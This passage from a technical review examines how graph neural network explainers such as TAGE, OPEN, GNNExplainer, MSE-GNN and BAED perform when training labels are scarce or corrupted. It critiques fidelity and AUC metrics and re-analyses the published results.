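$\mathcal{E}$ is the graph network, $T_\theta$ is the explainer, $p$ is a list of weights that marks some entries of the vector as important, and $\otimes$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The explainer has to find a subgraph that preserves the marked entries. During training $p$ is random, so the explainer is trained on many possible tasks. In practice, TAGE replaces the mutual information with a loss that rewards a subgraph for matching its own graph more closely than other graphs.

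To explain a prediction, TAGE takes the gradient of the classifier's highest class probability with respect to the vector, rescales it, and keeps only the positive entries as $p$. The classifier has been trained on labels by this point, but the explainer has not used any.

Xie and colleagues compared TAGE with PGExplainer on four molecular tasks. The scores show how far the class probability fell when the explanation was removed, so higher is better:

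| Task | Molecules in the dataset | PGExplainer trained on this task | Best PGExplainer trained on another task | TAGE trained on this dataset | TAGE trained on 2 million other molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE | 1,513 | 0.252 | 0.026 | 0.402 | 0.378 |
| HIV | 41,127 | 0.473 | 0.013 | 0.541 | 0.595 |
| BBBP | 2,039 | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.202 | 0.193 |
| SIDER | 1,427 | 0.444 | 0.012 | 0.516 | 0.521 |

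PGExplainer was almost useless on a task it hadn't been trained on, so a PGExplainer trained on tasks with many labels may not work on a new few-shot task. There were exceptions in an online-shop network, where the PGExplainer trained on buyers explained predictions about sellers better than the one trained on sellers (0.547 against 0.325). TAGE did hardly better when trained on 2 million unlabelled molecules than on 1,427. This suggests it doesn't need enormous datasets, but 1,427 is still far more than the ten examples in a 2-way 5-shot task.

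The scores varied a lot between molecules, with standard deviations often as large as the gaps between methods. Xie and colleagues reported only the better-explained of the two classes for every method, after finding that PGExplainer scored close to zero on the positive class of SIDER. A user who needs explanations for the other class might get much worse results.

TAGE assumes that the random weights used in training resemble the gradients it will later receive. It draws these weights from a Laplace distribution, in which most values are close to zero, and Xie and colleagues found that the gradients on their datasets had this shape. A classifier trained on ten examples might have gradients spread more evenly over the vector, breaking the assumption. TAGE also needs access to the model's node vectors, and the graphs it explains should resemble those it was trained on. If a few-shot method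 adjusts the graph network itself for each task, the vectors change and the explainer may need retraining.

### OPEN and its use of labels

A trained explainer can miss how the target model behaves on graphs that differ from the training graphs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues try to solve this in *Towards Comprehensive and Prerequisite-Free Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) with an explainer called OPEN. OPEN sorts the training graphs into groups with similar structure or features, called environments, and learns to sample explanations in each one. It keeps a sampled subgraph more often if the target model makes the same prediction for it as for the full graph.

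OPEN is "prerequisite-free" in the sense that it needs neither adjustable edge weights nor access to the model's internals, although it does take node vectors from the target model. It still uses labels. It compares nodes that share both an environment and a class label in order to separate the parts of a graph that reflect its environment from those related to its class. It also compares the target model's training loss on the full graph and on the subgraph, and that loss normally requires the true label.

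A shortage of labels could therefore harm OPEN directly. With 27 labelled documents, seven classes and three environments, each combination of class and environment would have 1.3 documents on average, which leaves very little to compare. The target model's predictions could replace the labels, but that would be a different method from the one Zhang and colleagues evaluated.

OPEN was tested on a larger version of Cora, with test documents that differed from the training documents in their number of links or in their words. The test measured how often the predicted class changed when everything outside the explanation was removed. When the number of links differed, the class changed for 50% of PGExplainer's explanations, 33% of OPEN's and 14% of GNNExplainer's. When the words differed, the figures were 59%, 27% and 12%. In that case, however, OPEN's explanations kept 36% of the edges and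 PGExplainer's only 20%, which made it easier for OPEN to preserve the prediction. On an artificial dataset in which the base of each graph changed, OPEN and PGExplainer were about equal, at 19% and 20%.

GNNExplainer did best on Cora while keeping only 18% to 23% of the edges. It fits each explanation separately, so it has no training set that could differ from the test documents. It was slower than OPEN in one of the two Cora tests (25 seconds against 7 for 100 explanations) and slightly faster in the other. The extra time would hardly matter for a few-shot model with only a handful of predictions to explain.

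## What experiments show when labels are few or wrong

Testing whether a shortage of labels harms explanations requires training models on different sets of labels and scoring the explanations. The closest experiments mostly corrupt labels instead of removing them.

### Four ways to score an explanation

Suppose a model gives a molecule a 0.95 probability of being mutagenic, and an explainer selects the nitro group. *Fidelity+* measures how far the probability drops when the explanation is deleted, and *fidelity−* how far it drops when everything else is deleted:

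$$\text{Fid}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(p_i(G_i) - p_i(G_i \setminus E_i)\big) \qquad \text{Fid}^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(p_i(G_i) - p_i(E_i)\big)$$

Here $E_i$ is the explanation for graph $G_i$, and $p_i$ is the target model's probability for the class it predicted on the full graph. If this probability is 0.95 for the full molecule, 0.30 without the nitro group and 0.90 with the nitro group alone, the molecule adds 0.65 to the sum for fidelity+ and 0.05 to that for fidelity−. A good explanation has a high fidelity+ and a fidelity− close to zero.

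The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is similar to fidelity− but compares the probabilities of all the classes:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_c P(c \mid G)\, \log \frac{P(c \mid G)}{P(c \mid E)}$$

It is zero when the model gives the same probabilities for the explanation as for the full graph, and larger when they differ. For the molecule above, it is 0.017.

When the correct explanation is known, researchers often use the *AUC*, or area under the curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the true subgraph $T$ gets a higher score than a randomly chosen edge from the rest of the graph $R$, with ties counting as half:

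$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|T|\,|R|} \sum_{i \in T} \sum_{j \in R} \Big( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \Big)$$

An AUC of 1 means that every true edge outranks every other edge, and random scores give an average AUC of 0.5. The same formula works for atoms. The AUC measures agreement with a known answer, while the other three scores measure how the model's output changes.

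### Perfect scores from a model that ignores the graph

If a model gives every graph, whether a full molecule or part of one, a 0.6 probability of being mutagenic, fidelity− is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$ and the KL divergence is $0.6 \log 1 + 0.4 \log 1 = 0$. Both scores are perfect for any subgraph an explainer returns, including a random one. Fidelity+ is also zero, which is correct, because deleting the explanation made no difference.

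Models that give nearly the same output for every input can turn up when labels are scarce. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, four standard graph networks probably put every DBLP document in the same class. Their accuracies were also identical with 2% and with 3% of the nodes labelled. The predicted probabilities could still vary a little, but if they varied only between 0.50 and 0.51, any explanation would have a fidelity− of 0.01 or less.

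An explanation can also easily get a low fidelity− by including too much of the graph. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explanations, points out that the full input is a faithful explanation, so a score means little unless the explanation's size is reported with it.

One safeguard is to score random subgraphs of the same size on the same model. If they score as well as the explainer's subgraphs, the explainer's score is not evidence that it found anything. Agarwal and colleagues found that random explanations, particularly random edges, were sometimes at least as faithful as those from established methods.

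### Corrupted labels

The most relevant early evidence comes from Zhong, Jiang and Mottin (2023), *On the Robustness of Post-hoc GNN Explainers to Label Noise*. They used 4,337 molecules from MUTAG, 6,940 sentences in graph form from Graph-Twitter, and two artificial datasets of 1,000 graphs each. On each dataset they trained a graph convolutional network (GCN) and a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up the neighbours' vectors and passes the sum through a small neural network. They replaced between 5% and 100% of the training labels with wrong ones, left the test labels unchanged, and ran GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on the test graphs. They averaged the results over three runs.

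Each graph in the artificial dataset BA-2motifs is a random network with either a house-shaped group of nodes or a cycle attached. With 25% of the training labels wrong, the GIN's accuracy rose from 0.980 to 0.990, while GNNExplainer's fidelity+ fell from 0.486 to 0.205. On Graph-Twitter with 20% wrong labels, the GCN's accuracy stayed at 0.635, but GNNExplainer's fidelity+ fell from 0.605 to 0.186. Zhong and colleagues conclude that even minor label noise, which barely affects a model's accuracy, substantially harms the quality of explanations.

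But a drop in probability depends on the model's confidence, so fidelity+ can fall without any change in the chosen edges. If deleting the explanation leaves a model undecided at 50%, the drop is 0.49 for a model that was 99% confident and 0.20 for one that was 70% confident. Accuracy is the same in both cases because both confidences are above 50%. These drops are very close to the scores for BA-2motifs.

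Wrong labels should reduce confidence in just this way. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the labels in a two-class task is wrong. Graphs with a house then carry the label "house" only $1-\lambda$ of the time, and the training loss is lowest when the model gives them that probability. If deleting the explanation always takes the probability to 0.5, fidelity+ should be $|0.5 - \lambda|$, even if the explainer works equally well at every noise level. The table compares this prediction with the results for GNNExplainer and the GIN on BA-2motifs:

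| Wrong training labels | Accuracy | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ predicted from confidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.980 | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.995 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.970 | 0.231 | 0.230 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.990 | 0.205 | 0.204 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.505 | −0.002 | −0.002 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.000 | 0.209 | 0.200 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.005 | 0.477 | 0.476 | 0.50 |

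The prediction is never off by more than 0.07. It also accounts for the recovery when more than 50% of labels are wrong, which Zhong and colleagues found surprising. When all the labels are wrong in a two-class task, the model learns the classes perfectly but with their names swapped, so it becomes confident again. The observed scores are a little lower than predicted when between 10% and 25% of labels are wrong. Some explanations may be worse in that range, or the model may be less confident than the calculation assumes.

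The calculation is less accurate in other cases. Graph-Twitter has three classes, and with 20% wrong labels the calculation predicts a 30% fall in fidelity+, but the observed fall was 69%. This may be because the model was over-confident to begin with, since it was right only 63.5% of the time. On MUTAG with 25% wrong labels and a GCN, the predicted fall is 50%, and the observed falls were 62% for GNNExplainer and 34% for PGExplainer. With only three runs, it's hard to say how much of that difference is due to the explainers.

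Zhong and colleagues plotted the predicted probabilities of ten test graphs from each dataset and found that noise shifted them even when the predicted class stayed correct. They suggested this shift as the main reason for the fall in fidelity+. They still treat the fall as damage to the explanations, which their data can't establish. Checking whether the edges' importance ranking changed would be more informative. Another option is to measure the drop in log-odds, although that also shrinks when the model's class scores do.

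Fidelity− improves from 0.486 to about zero as the share of wrong labels rises to 50%, because training on random labels does little to make a model distinguish between graphs. Zhong and colleagues therefore reject the metric for studying robustness to noise.

The scores are odd even on clean labels. Fidelity+ should be much higher than fidelity−, but the two were equal to three decimal places in six of the eight combinations of artificial dataset, network and explainer. In those six, keeping only the explanation damaged the prediction as much as deleting it. Perhaps the network detected the house and classified every other graph as a cycle. Any deletion that broke the house would then remove nearly all of the predicted probability, while deletions in a cycle graph would not lower it. With equal numbers of house and cycle graphs, both scores would average about 0.5 for many different choices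 of edges. Comparison with a random explanation would have helped to check this, but Zhong and colleagues compared only the two explainers.

A model's fault can easily be mistaken for the explainer's. For one MUTAG molecule, PGExplainer highlighted the NO2 group when all the training labels were wrong, but not when half of them were. In a two-class task, labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about NO2. If the model hadn't learned to use the group, an accurate explanation would have left it out.

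### Why wrong labels are a poor substitute for few labels

The BA-2motifs networks trained on 700 graphs. With 25% of the labels wrong, they still had 525 correct ones, far more than any few-shot task provides. The 175 wrong labels contradicted the correct ones, and this contradiction pulls the model's probabilities towards 0.75.

Because ten correct labels don't contradict each other, a model can fit them all through a feature that matches them by chance and become almost certain of its predictions. Deleting that feature could then lower the predicted probability from 0.99 to 0.50, which would give the explanation a high fidelity+ even though the pattern it identifies is spurious. Wrong labels can instead lower the score of an explanation that identifies a genuine pattern, though both explanations may be faithful to the model.

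### Shuffled labels and known answers

A score based on ranking avoids much of the confidence problem. *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) used one such score, the AUC, on tasks where it was known which atoms determined the label. One task was to recognise molecules containing a benzene ring. Others required two or three chemical groups together, such as a fluoride and a carbonyl. These tasks had 1,200 molecules for every combination of groups present and absent, so a model couldn't succeed by looking for only one of the groups.

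One study shuffled the labels of 0% to 100% of the training set and measured the model's accuracy and the AUC of its explanations. It then used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to check whether the two fell together. Shuffling is milder than what Zhong and colleagues did, because a shuffled label in a balanced two-class task is still right half the time.

*Class activation mapping* (CAM) multiplies each node's final vector by the model's output weights. The quality of its explanations usually rose and fell with the model's performance, and CAM had the highest correlation between the two overall. In the benzene task with a GCN, its AUC followed the model's performance closely, but the AUC of a simpler method, which multiplies the input by its gradient, did not.

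Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues take a close correlation as a sign of faithfulness, whereas Zhong and colleagues treat falling scores as a weakness of the explainer. For the AUC, the first reading makes more sense, because a model trained on shuffled labels is less likely to use the benzene ring, so a faithful explainer should stop highlighting it.

The correlation between AUC and accuracy doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful. AUC would also fall with accuracy if bad training made a model's gradients too noisy to be useful. The deletion test described earlier could show whether the explanations are faithful.

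Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues didn't vary the number of labels either. They did explain networks with random starting weights, which had learned from no labels, and those explanations were no better than chance on average. Their results don't show how quickly explanations approach the known answer as the number of labelled molecules grows from zero to thousands.

### Varying the number of labels

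Experiments that change the number of training labels and also score the explanations seem to be rare. Chen and colleagues provide one in their appendix, where they compare labelling ratios of 2% and 3% on seven datasets. On Cora this means about 54 labels against 81, and on Wisconsin about five against seven or eight. Their faithfulness score is better when it is lower:

| Dataset | GNNExplainer, 2% labelled | GNNExplainer, 3% labelled | Change with more labels |
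|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.022 | 0.018 | better |
| Citeseer | 0.017 | 0.042 | worse |
| Pubmed | 0.250 | 0.289 | worse |
| Wiki | 1.117 | 1.177 | worse |
| DBLP | 2.224 | 2.050 | better |
| Wisconsin | 0.021 | 0.007 | better |
| CoauthorCS | 3.216 | 3.521 | worse |

With more labels, GNNExplainer's scores improved on three datasets and worsened on four. If explainers needed many labels to work, the scores should have improved on most datasets. Five of the other six gradient-based methods in the table improved and worsened on the same datasets as GNNExplainer, and PGExplainer differed only on DBLP. This close agreement suggests that the changes came mainly from something the explainers shared, such as the retrained network or the choice of labelled nodes.

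The range is too narrow to support firm conclusions. The table gives no spread over repeated runs, and because BAED trains on pseudo-labels, the true labels affected the network only indirectly. The paper's main comparison of explainers doesn't help, because its scores for these seven datasets match the 3% rows in the appendix after rounding, although the paper says it uses a labelling ratio of 1%.

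Brain imaging studies often have few patients. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Connectome-Based Brain Disorder Analysis* (2022), which trains a shared explanation mask on brain networks, names small datasets as a possible limitation and suggests training across several of them. The concern is reasonable, but measuring the effect of dataset size would require training the same model on different numbers of patients.

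Some benchmarks exclude weakly trained models. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a comparison of many explainers, discarded every model with a training accuracy below 0.95 to avoid explaining models that had learned nothing sensible. On its datasets, this rule also ensured that training and test accuracy were similar. The rule wouldn't work in a few-shot task, because a model can fit every training example using an accidental pattern.

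A proper experiment would also have to control for training length. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues noticed that the AUC of explanations declined late in training, even when the model wasn't overfitting. If the model with ten labels trains for longer after fitting its data than the model with 1,000, the extra training could cause a difference between their explanations.

### Changing only the random seed

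Explanations also vary when the labels stay the same. *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task* (Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov, 2026) tested GNNExplainer on two kinds of artificial 300-node graphs. An Erdős–Rényi graph has edges placed at random, while a Barabási–Albert graph grows by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones, which produces a few hubs.

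Each node had four features:

- its *degree*, or number of links
- the average degree of its neighbours
- its *clustering coefficient*, the share of possible links between its neighbours that exist
- its *core number*, the largest $k$ for which the node belongs to a group where everyone has at least $k$ links within the group

GCNs, GINs and graph attention networks with one to four layers all learned to classify the graphs perfectly, but the importance that GNNExplainer gave to the features depended on the type of model, the number of layers, the size of the node vectors and the random seed. Only the clustering coefficient had consistently low importance, as theory predicts. The results also varied when the models classified randomised versions of four real networks, including the internet and US airports.

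All the models had perfect accuracy, so labels were not the problem here. An experiment with few labels therefore needs a comparison with many labels. Without one, researchers may conclude that scarcity caused changes that would have happened anyway.

This study trained a new model for each seed, so its results mix changes in the model with changes in the explainer. *GNNX-BENCH* isolated changes in the explainer by running three instances of each explainer on the same trained network. The explanations changed, but their quality stayed about the same. Saliency avoids this problem. As *Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI* (2024) notes, its scores are fixed for a given model and input, so any change after retraining must come from the model.

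The amount of variation differs widely between applications. *A comparative analysis of graph neural networks and classical machine learning* trained five GCNs with different seeds to predict antibiotic resistance from bacterial genomes, and ran GNNExplainer on the same ten correctly classified genomes for each. Pairs of models shared an average of about 24 of their 50 most important genes, and 19 genes appeared in all five lists. The study treats the highlighted genes as hypotheses rather than proven causes of resistance, which seems right. The 19 shared genes are the obvious ones to investigate first, but five models trained on the same data can share a spurious pattern.

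Agreement was much higher in *Learning Multi-Scale Hypergraph for High-Order Brain Connectivity Analysis* (2026). Its lists of the 20 most important brain regions had an overlap above 0.80 across seeds on an Alzheimer's dataset and above 0.73 on a Parkinson's dataset, or roughly 17 to 18 shared regions. This shows that explanations can stay similar when a model is retrained. However, the model learns these importance values during training, so they aren't post-hoc explanations, and the result doesn't show that GNNExplainer would be equally stable on the same data.

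### When the known answer is the wrong one

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected degree to be the most important feature, because Barabási–Albert and Erdős–Rényi graphs differ mainly in their degree distributions. GNNExplainer usually didn't rank degree first for the GCNs, and they count this against it. But the networks may not have needed degree. In a Barabási–Albert graph where each new node attaches with three links, nearly every node has a core number of 3, whereas core numbers vary in an Erdős–Rényi graph. A network could classify the graphs perfectly from core numbers alone, and an explainer would then be correct to rank core number first.

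According to Agarwal and colleagues, *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber and colleagues, 2021) warns that the pattern researchers treat as the correct explanation may not match what the network learned, and introduces three benchmark datasets meant to avoid this mismatch. *BAGEL* likewise notes that it isn't always clear whether a model used the supposedly correct explanation.

The AUC can penalise an accurate explanation heavily. For example, a molecule may have 19 atoms, nine of which form the annotated answer, a benzene ring with a nitro group attached. If the model uses only the nitro group, a faithful explainer gives that group's three atoms a score of 1 and all the others 0, for an AUC of 0.67. An explainer that highlights all nine atoms gets an AUC of 1, although the model does not use the ring.

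If the model had trained on ten molecules and learned to rely on a chlorine atom outside the annotated answer, a faithful explainer would highlight only the chlorine and get an AUC of 0.45, slightly worse than random. A researcher who compared this with the explainer's AUC on a well-trained model would conclude that explanations get worse as labels become scarcer, even though the explainer had correctly identified what each model relied on.

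Some predictions have no positive evidence. If a network detects houses and classifies everything else as a cycle, the edges of the cycle aren't the reason for a "cycle" prediction. An explainer that gave all edges the same score would be accurate but have an AUC of 0.5.

Known answers are still useful. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues compared the accuracy of explanations only for models with over 95% predictive performance, and their balanced datasets ruled out many shortcuts. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) found that scores based on changes in the model's output correlated strongly with scores against the known answer on three datasets. This supports using output-based scores when no answer is available, at least for models that have learned the intended pattern, but with few labels it is uncertain whether a model has learned it.

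Before using the AUC to judge an explainer, one can check whether the model relies on the annotated subgraph. *GInX-Eval* (2023) includes the known correct explanation among those it tests, along with random scores and an inverted version that marks every true edge as unimportant. On a few-shot model, one could delete the annotated subgraph from each test graph and compare the change in prediction with the change after deleting a random subgraph of the same size. If deleting the annotated subgraph changes the prediction no more than deleting a random one, the model probably isn't using it, and a low AUC is no evidence against the explainer.

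## Explanation methods designed for few labels

At least two explanation methods are designed for cases with few labels. MSE-GNN (2024) learns how to explain by training on many other labelled tasks, and BAED (2026) estimates the missing labels. Both build a new model that predicts from its own explanation, so neither can explain an already trained network.

### How MSE-GNN learns to explain

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Few-shot Self-explaining Graph Neural Networks*, start from the problem that self-explaining models need a lot of training data. Their example is drug trials, where safety concerns limit the number of participants. MSE-GNN classifies whole graphs. In a 2-way 5-shot task, it works as follows:

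1. A graph network turns every node of the ten labelled graphs into a vector. The average over a graph's nodes represents the graph, and the average over the five graphs of a class is that class's *prototype*.
2. The explainer, which has its own graph network, gives each node $v$ a score between 0 and 1:

$$m_v = \sigma\big(\mathrm{MLP}([h'_v; P])\big)$$

3. The predictor receives the graph's node vectors, weighted by these scores and merged into one, together with the prototypes. It outputs a class.

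Here $h'_v$ is the explainer's vector for the node and $P$ contains the two prototypes. Because the prototypes are part of the input, the same node can get different scores in two tasks even if the explainer's weights stay the same.

The training loss has three parts. The first compares the prediction with the true label. The second keeps the average node score close to a chosen value. With a value of 0.1 and about 75 nodes per graph, the explanation amounts to seven or eight nodes. The third uses artificial examples that combine the selected part of one graph with the unselected part of another and keep the first graph's label. These examples should teach the predictor to ignore the unselected part, and ten graphs give 100 of them.

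Ten graphs are still too few to train all of this, so Peng and colleagues use *meta-training*, or training on many small tasks from other classes. Each round draws one task and updates only the predictor, five times, on the support set. The loss on the query set then updates everything, including the explainer and the predictor's starting weights. The explainer stays frozen on a new task, so its weights can't adapt to a pattern that fits the ten graphs by chance.

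### Explanations with and without meta-training

Peng and colleagues tested 2-way 5-shot tasks on artificial graphs, each with a known part that determines its class. They compared MSE-GNN with GREA and CAL, two self-explaining models from 2022:

| Model | Accuracy (GIN) | Explanation AUC (GIN) | Accuracy (GraphSAGE) | Explanation AUC (GraphSAGE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREA | 0.697 | 0.493 | 0.697 | 0.493 |
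| CAL | 0.725 | 0.474 | 0.749 | 0.508 |
| GREA with meta-training | 0.873 | 0.675 | 0.918 | 0.710 |
| CAL with meta-training | 0.845 | 0.620 | 0.910 | 0.686 |
| MSE-GNN | 0.910 | 0.700 | 0.920 | 0.719 |

(The 0.675 comes from an ablation study, a test that removes parts of the method. Its starting model has exactly the same accuracies as GREA with meta-training, so it appears to be the same model.)

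Without meta-training, the explanations were no better than random scores. This is good evidence that self-explaining models depend on labels, since the true label guides which nodes they select. Peng and colleagues didn't test any post-hoc explainers, so the result isn't evidence about those. They also trained ASMAML, a few-shot classifier that gives no explanations, and it reached an accuracy of 0.891 with GIN. Running GNNExplainer on it would have tested whether a post-hoc method can find the known patterns in the same tasks.

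Most of the improvement comes from meta-training. It raised GREA's AUC from 0.49 to 0.67 with GIN, and MSE-GNN's additions raised it to 0.70. With GraphSAGE, the additions raised AUC by only 0.009, which is less than the standard deviation of either score. On MNIST-sp, where the graphs are images of handwritten digits, meta-training raised GREA's AUC with GIN from 0.48 to 0.79, and MSE-GNN reached 0.82. Meta-training lowered CAL's AUC to 0.17, but CAL had learned to recognise digits from the background.

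MSE-GNN's accuracy and explanation quality on the artificial graphs also improved when Peng and colleagues added more labelled examples to the new task's support set. One reason may be that each prototype then averages over more graphs, which makes the explainer's input steadier.

The explanation may still leave out something the predictor uses. According to the formulas, the first graph network processes the *full* graph before the scores are applied to its node vectors. Each vector therefore already contains information from nodes two or three steps away, including nodes with low scores. The scores are also rarely exactly zero. To check an explanation, one could delete the unselected nodes from the input graph and rerun the whole model.

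### The labels behind meta-training

Meta-training uses five of the artificial dataset's ten classes, which is between 2,500 and 5,000 labelled graphs, since the paper gives two sizes for the dataset. For MNIST-sp, it uses about 35,000 labelled graphs. For SIDER, a dataset of drug side effects, it uses 19 of the 27 yes-or-no tasks on 1,427 molecules, or about 27,000 labels. So MSE-GNN suits a new task in a field that already has many labelled tasks, but it doesn't help a bank that has investigated only 27 accounts in total.

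The new classes must also resemble the old ones in what makes a good explanation. In the artificial graphs, the explainer can learn to distinguish the part that determines the class from the rest, and this ability transfers to new classes built in the same way. Transfer might be harder with real molecules. On the two molecular datasets, Peng and colleagues measured only how well the models classified, because these datasets have no known correct explanations.

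Guan and colleagues object to relying on labelled base classes, so they build training tasks without them. They pick random nodes as anchors and treat the nodes with the most similar features to each anchor as members of its class. An explainer like MSE-GNN's could in principle train on such tasks, but it would learn which parts make two examples similar, and those parts don't always determine the label. For instance, two molecules can differ only in whether a nitro group sits on the ring, and only one of them may be mutagenic.

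Meta-learning can also change the target model to make it easier to explain. Spinelli, Scardapane and Uncini (2021), in *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, train a network so that GNNExplainer, started afresh on randomly chosen nodes, quickly reaches a low error. They report that explanations were consistently easier to produce, without loss of accuracy. This could be useful with few labels, when many different models fit equally well and one can choose a model that is easy to explain. But an easily explained model can still rely on an accidental pattern, and its explanations don't apply to a network trained in the ordinary way.

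### How BAED fills in the missing labels

BAED classifies the nodes of one large graph. Labels are few, and only the labelled nodes have visible features. It has five steps:

1. A support vector machine, which is a simple classifier, learns from the features of the labelled nodes and gives each of them a probability for every class. All other nodes start with equal probabilities.
2. *Belief propagation* spreads these probabilities along the edges. The result is a pseudo-label for every node, in the form of class probabilities.
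3. An auxiliary graph network learns to predict the pseudo-labels from the starting probabilities and the graph.
4. The network's gradients score the edges. Beginning with the node to be classified, BAED keeps adding the node attached by the highest-scoring edge until it has a subgraph of at most five nodes.
5. Belief propagation runs again on this subgraph alone and makes the final prediction.

In belief propagation, each node sends its neighbours a message about which classes they are likely to have. The message from node $j$ to node $i$ is

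$$m_{j\to i}(c_i) \propto \sum_{c_j} \psi(c_i, c_j)\, \phi_j(c_j) \prod_{k \in N(j)\setminus i} m_{k\to j}(c_j)$$

where $\phi_j$ is node $j$'s starting probability and the product runs over the messages from its other neighbours. The function $\psi$ states how likely two linked nodes are to have a given pair of classes. It is $\epsilon$ if the classes are the same and $(1-\epsilon)/(|C|-1)$ if they differ, where $|C|$ is the number of classes. Multiplying a node's starting probability by all its incoming messages, and rescaling so that the classes add up to 1, gives the pseudo-label.

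Suppose document A links to B and B links to C. There are two classes, and $\epsilon$ is 0.9. Only A has a label, and its starting probability for genetic algorithms is 0.9.

- A's message to B gives genetic algorithms $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$.
- B starts with equal probabilities, so its message to C depends only on A's message and gives $0.9 \times 0.82 + 0.1 \times 0.18 = 0.756$.
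- C and B send nothing informative in the other direction. The pseudo-labels are therefore 0.90 for A, 0.82 for B and 0.76 for C.

The probability falls with distance, but C still gets A's class. The same holds for any subgraph without loops that contains a single labelled node, if $\epsilon$ is above an even share ($1/|C|$). With 1% of the nodes labelled, a five-node subgraph rarely contains two labels, so BAED's final prediction usually copies the class of one labelled node.

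The appendix gives $\epsilon$ as 0.1, which would make B 82% likely to belong to the *other* class. In a separate test of $\epsilon$ values on Cora, the results for 0.9 match the paper's main results, so Chen and colleagues probably used 0.9 there.

### Accuracy when the features are hidden

With 1% of Cora's documents labelled, BAED's accuracy was 51.8%, and the best competing method, a graph convolutional network, reached 31.1%. That network received the same averaged features for 99% of the documents. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, a network of the same type reached 56.9% with 1% of Cora's labels and all features available. The two papers chose their labelled documents differently, but the comparison still suggests that missing features explain much of the first network's low accuracy.

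*Label propagation*, an older method that spreads labels through a graph, is a fairer comparison because it doesn't use features. It scored 62.3% on Cora in the same 2018 tests, which is higher than BAED's score. Chen and colleagues used it as a baseline for explanations but not for accuracy.

On Citeseer the order reverses. Label propagation scored 40.2% with 1% of the labels, and BAED scored 78.7%. None of the methods in the 2018 paper got above 71.2%, even with 5% of the labels and all the features. A method with fewer labels and hidden features would not normally do so much better, so this result needs independent replication.

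Chen and colleagues also ran parts of BAED separately. The table shows the percentage of nodes that each version classified correctly:

| Dataset | Belief propagation on the full graph | Network with BAED's augmented labels | Network with raw features | Complete BAED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 16.7 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 51.8 |
| Citeseer | 9.0 | 18.2 | 20.2 | 78.7 |
| PubMed | 47.5 | 39.4 | 40.0 | 50.7 |
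| Wiki | 8.1 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| DBLP | 55.1 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 69.8 |
| Wisconsin | 35.8 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 54.7 |
| CoauthorCS | 45.2 | 12.6 | 22.6 | 19.2 |

BAED's figures for Wiki and Wisconsin match the appendix results with 2% of nodes labelled, while those for the other five match the main results with 1% labelled. The table therefore seems to mix two labelling ratios.

Belief propagation on the full graph also produces the pseudo-labels, so the first column should show their accuracy. On Cora, they are wrong for about five documents in six. On Citeseer, which has six classes, they are less accurate than random guessing. Chen and colleagues argue that sparse labels leave belief propagation vulnerable to noise in a node's neighbourhood. The setting of $\epsilon$ could be another cause. A value of 0.1 is below an even share among the classes on Cora (1/7) and Citeseer (1/6), so it would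 push neighbours towards different classes, but it is above an even share on CoauthorCS (1/15), where belief propagation worked well. The results on PubMed and DBLP fit this explanation less well.

The two networks in the middle columns have different inputs but identical accuracies on Cora, DBLP and Wisconsin, probably because both put every node in the same class. If so, the network that BAED uses to select its explanations can't classify nodes on these datasets, although its gradients might still point towards labelled nodes.

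BAED's clearest failure is on CoauthorCS, where it scored 0.192 with saliency and 0.210 with integrated gradients, against 0.280 for SGC, a simplified graph convolutional network. The subgraphs seem to have discarded useful evidence, since belief propagation scored 0.452 on the full graph and restricting it to five nodes cut this to 0.192. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the graph is too dense, with about 18 links per node, so that messages from other classes interfere. That explanation fits poorly with the full-graph score, and with BAED's good result on CoauthorPhy, which is even denser (0.536 against 0.352 for the best competitor).

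### BAED's evidence about explanations

Chen and colleagues ran their seven gradient-based explainers only inside BAED and compared them with five methods that don't use a graph network, including LIME. Their results therefore don't show that integrated gradients or GNNExplainer would have done worse without BAED.

The reported 12.7% improvement in faithfulness is the average, over eight datasets, of the gap between the best of the seven BAED methods and the best of the other five. Taking the best of seven gives BAED more chances to get a good score by luck. On Wisconsin, the 14.3% improvement is the difference between 0.006 and 0.007.

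Nearly every method scored about 0.007 on Wisconsin, including DeepWalk, which builds node vectors from random walks and doesn't use the model's predictions. If a subgraph chosen without using the model scores as well as one chosen by integrated gradients, the score can't be used to distinguish good explanations from bad ones on that dataset.

These scores also seem to come from 3% of the labels, not the stated 1%, as the earlier comparison with the appendix showed. Between 2% and 3%, integrated gradients improved on three datasets and worsened on four, as did GNNExplainer. DeepWalk doesn't learn from labels, yet its scores moved in the same direction on six of the seven datasets, which is further evidence that the explainers didn't cause the changes.

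The settings of belief propagation matter at least as much as the choice of explainer. On Cora, the faithfulness score was 0.004 with $\epsilon$ at 0.80 and 0.016 at 0.90. With $\epsilon$ fixed, the seven explainers' scores ranged only from 0.010 to 0.018.

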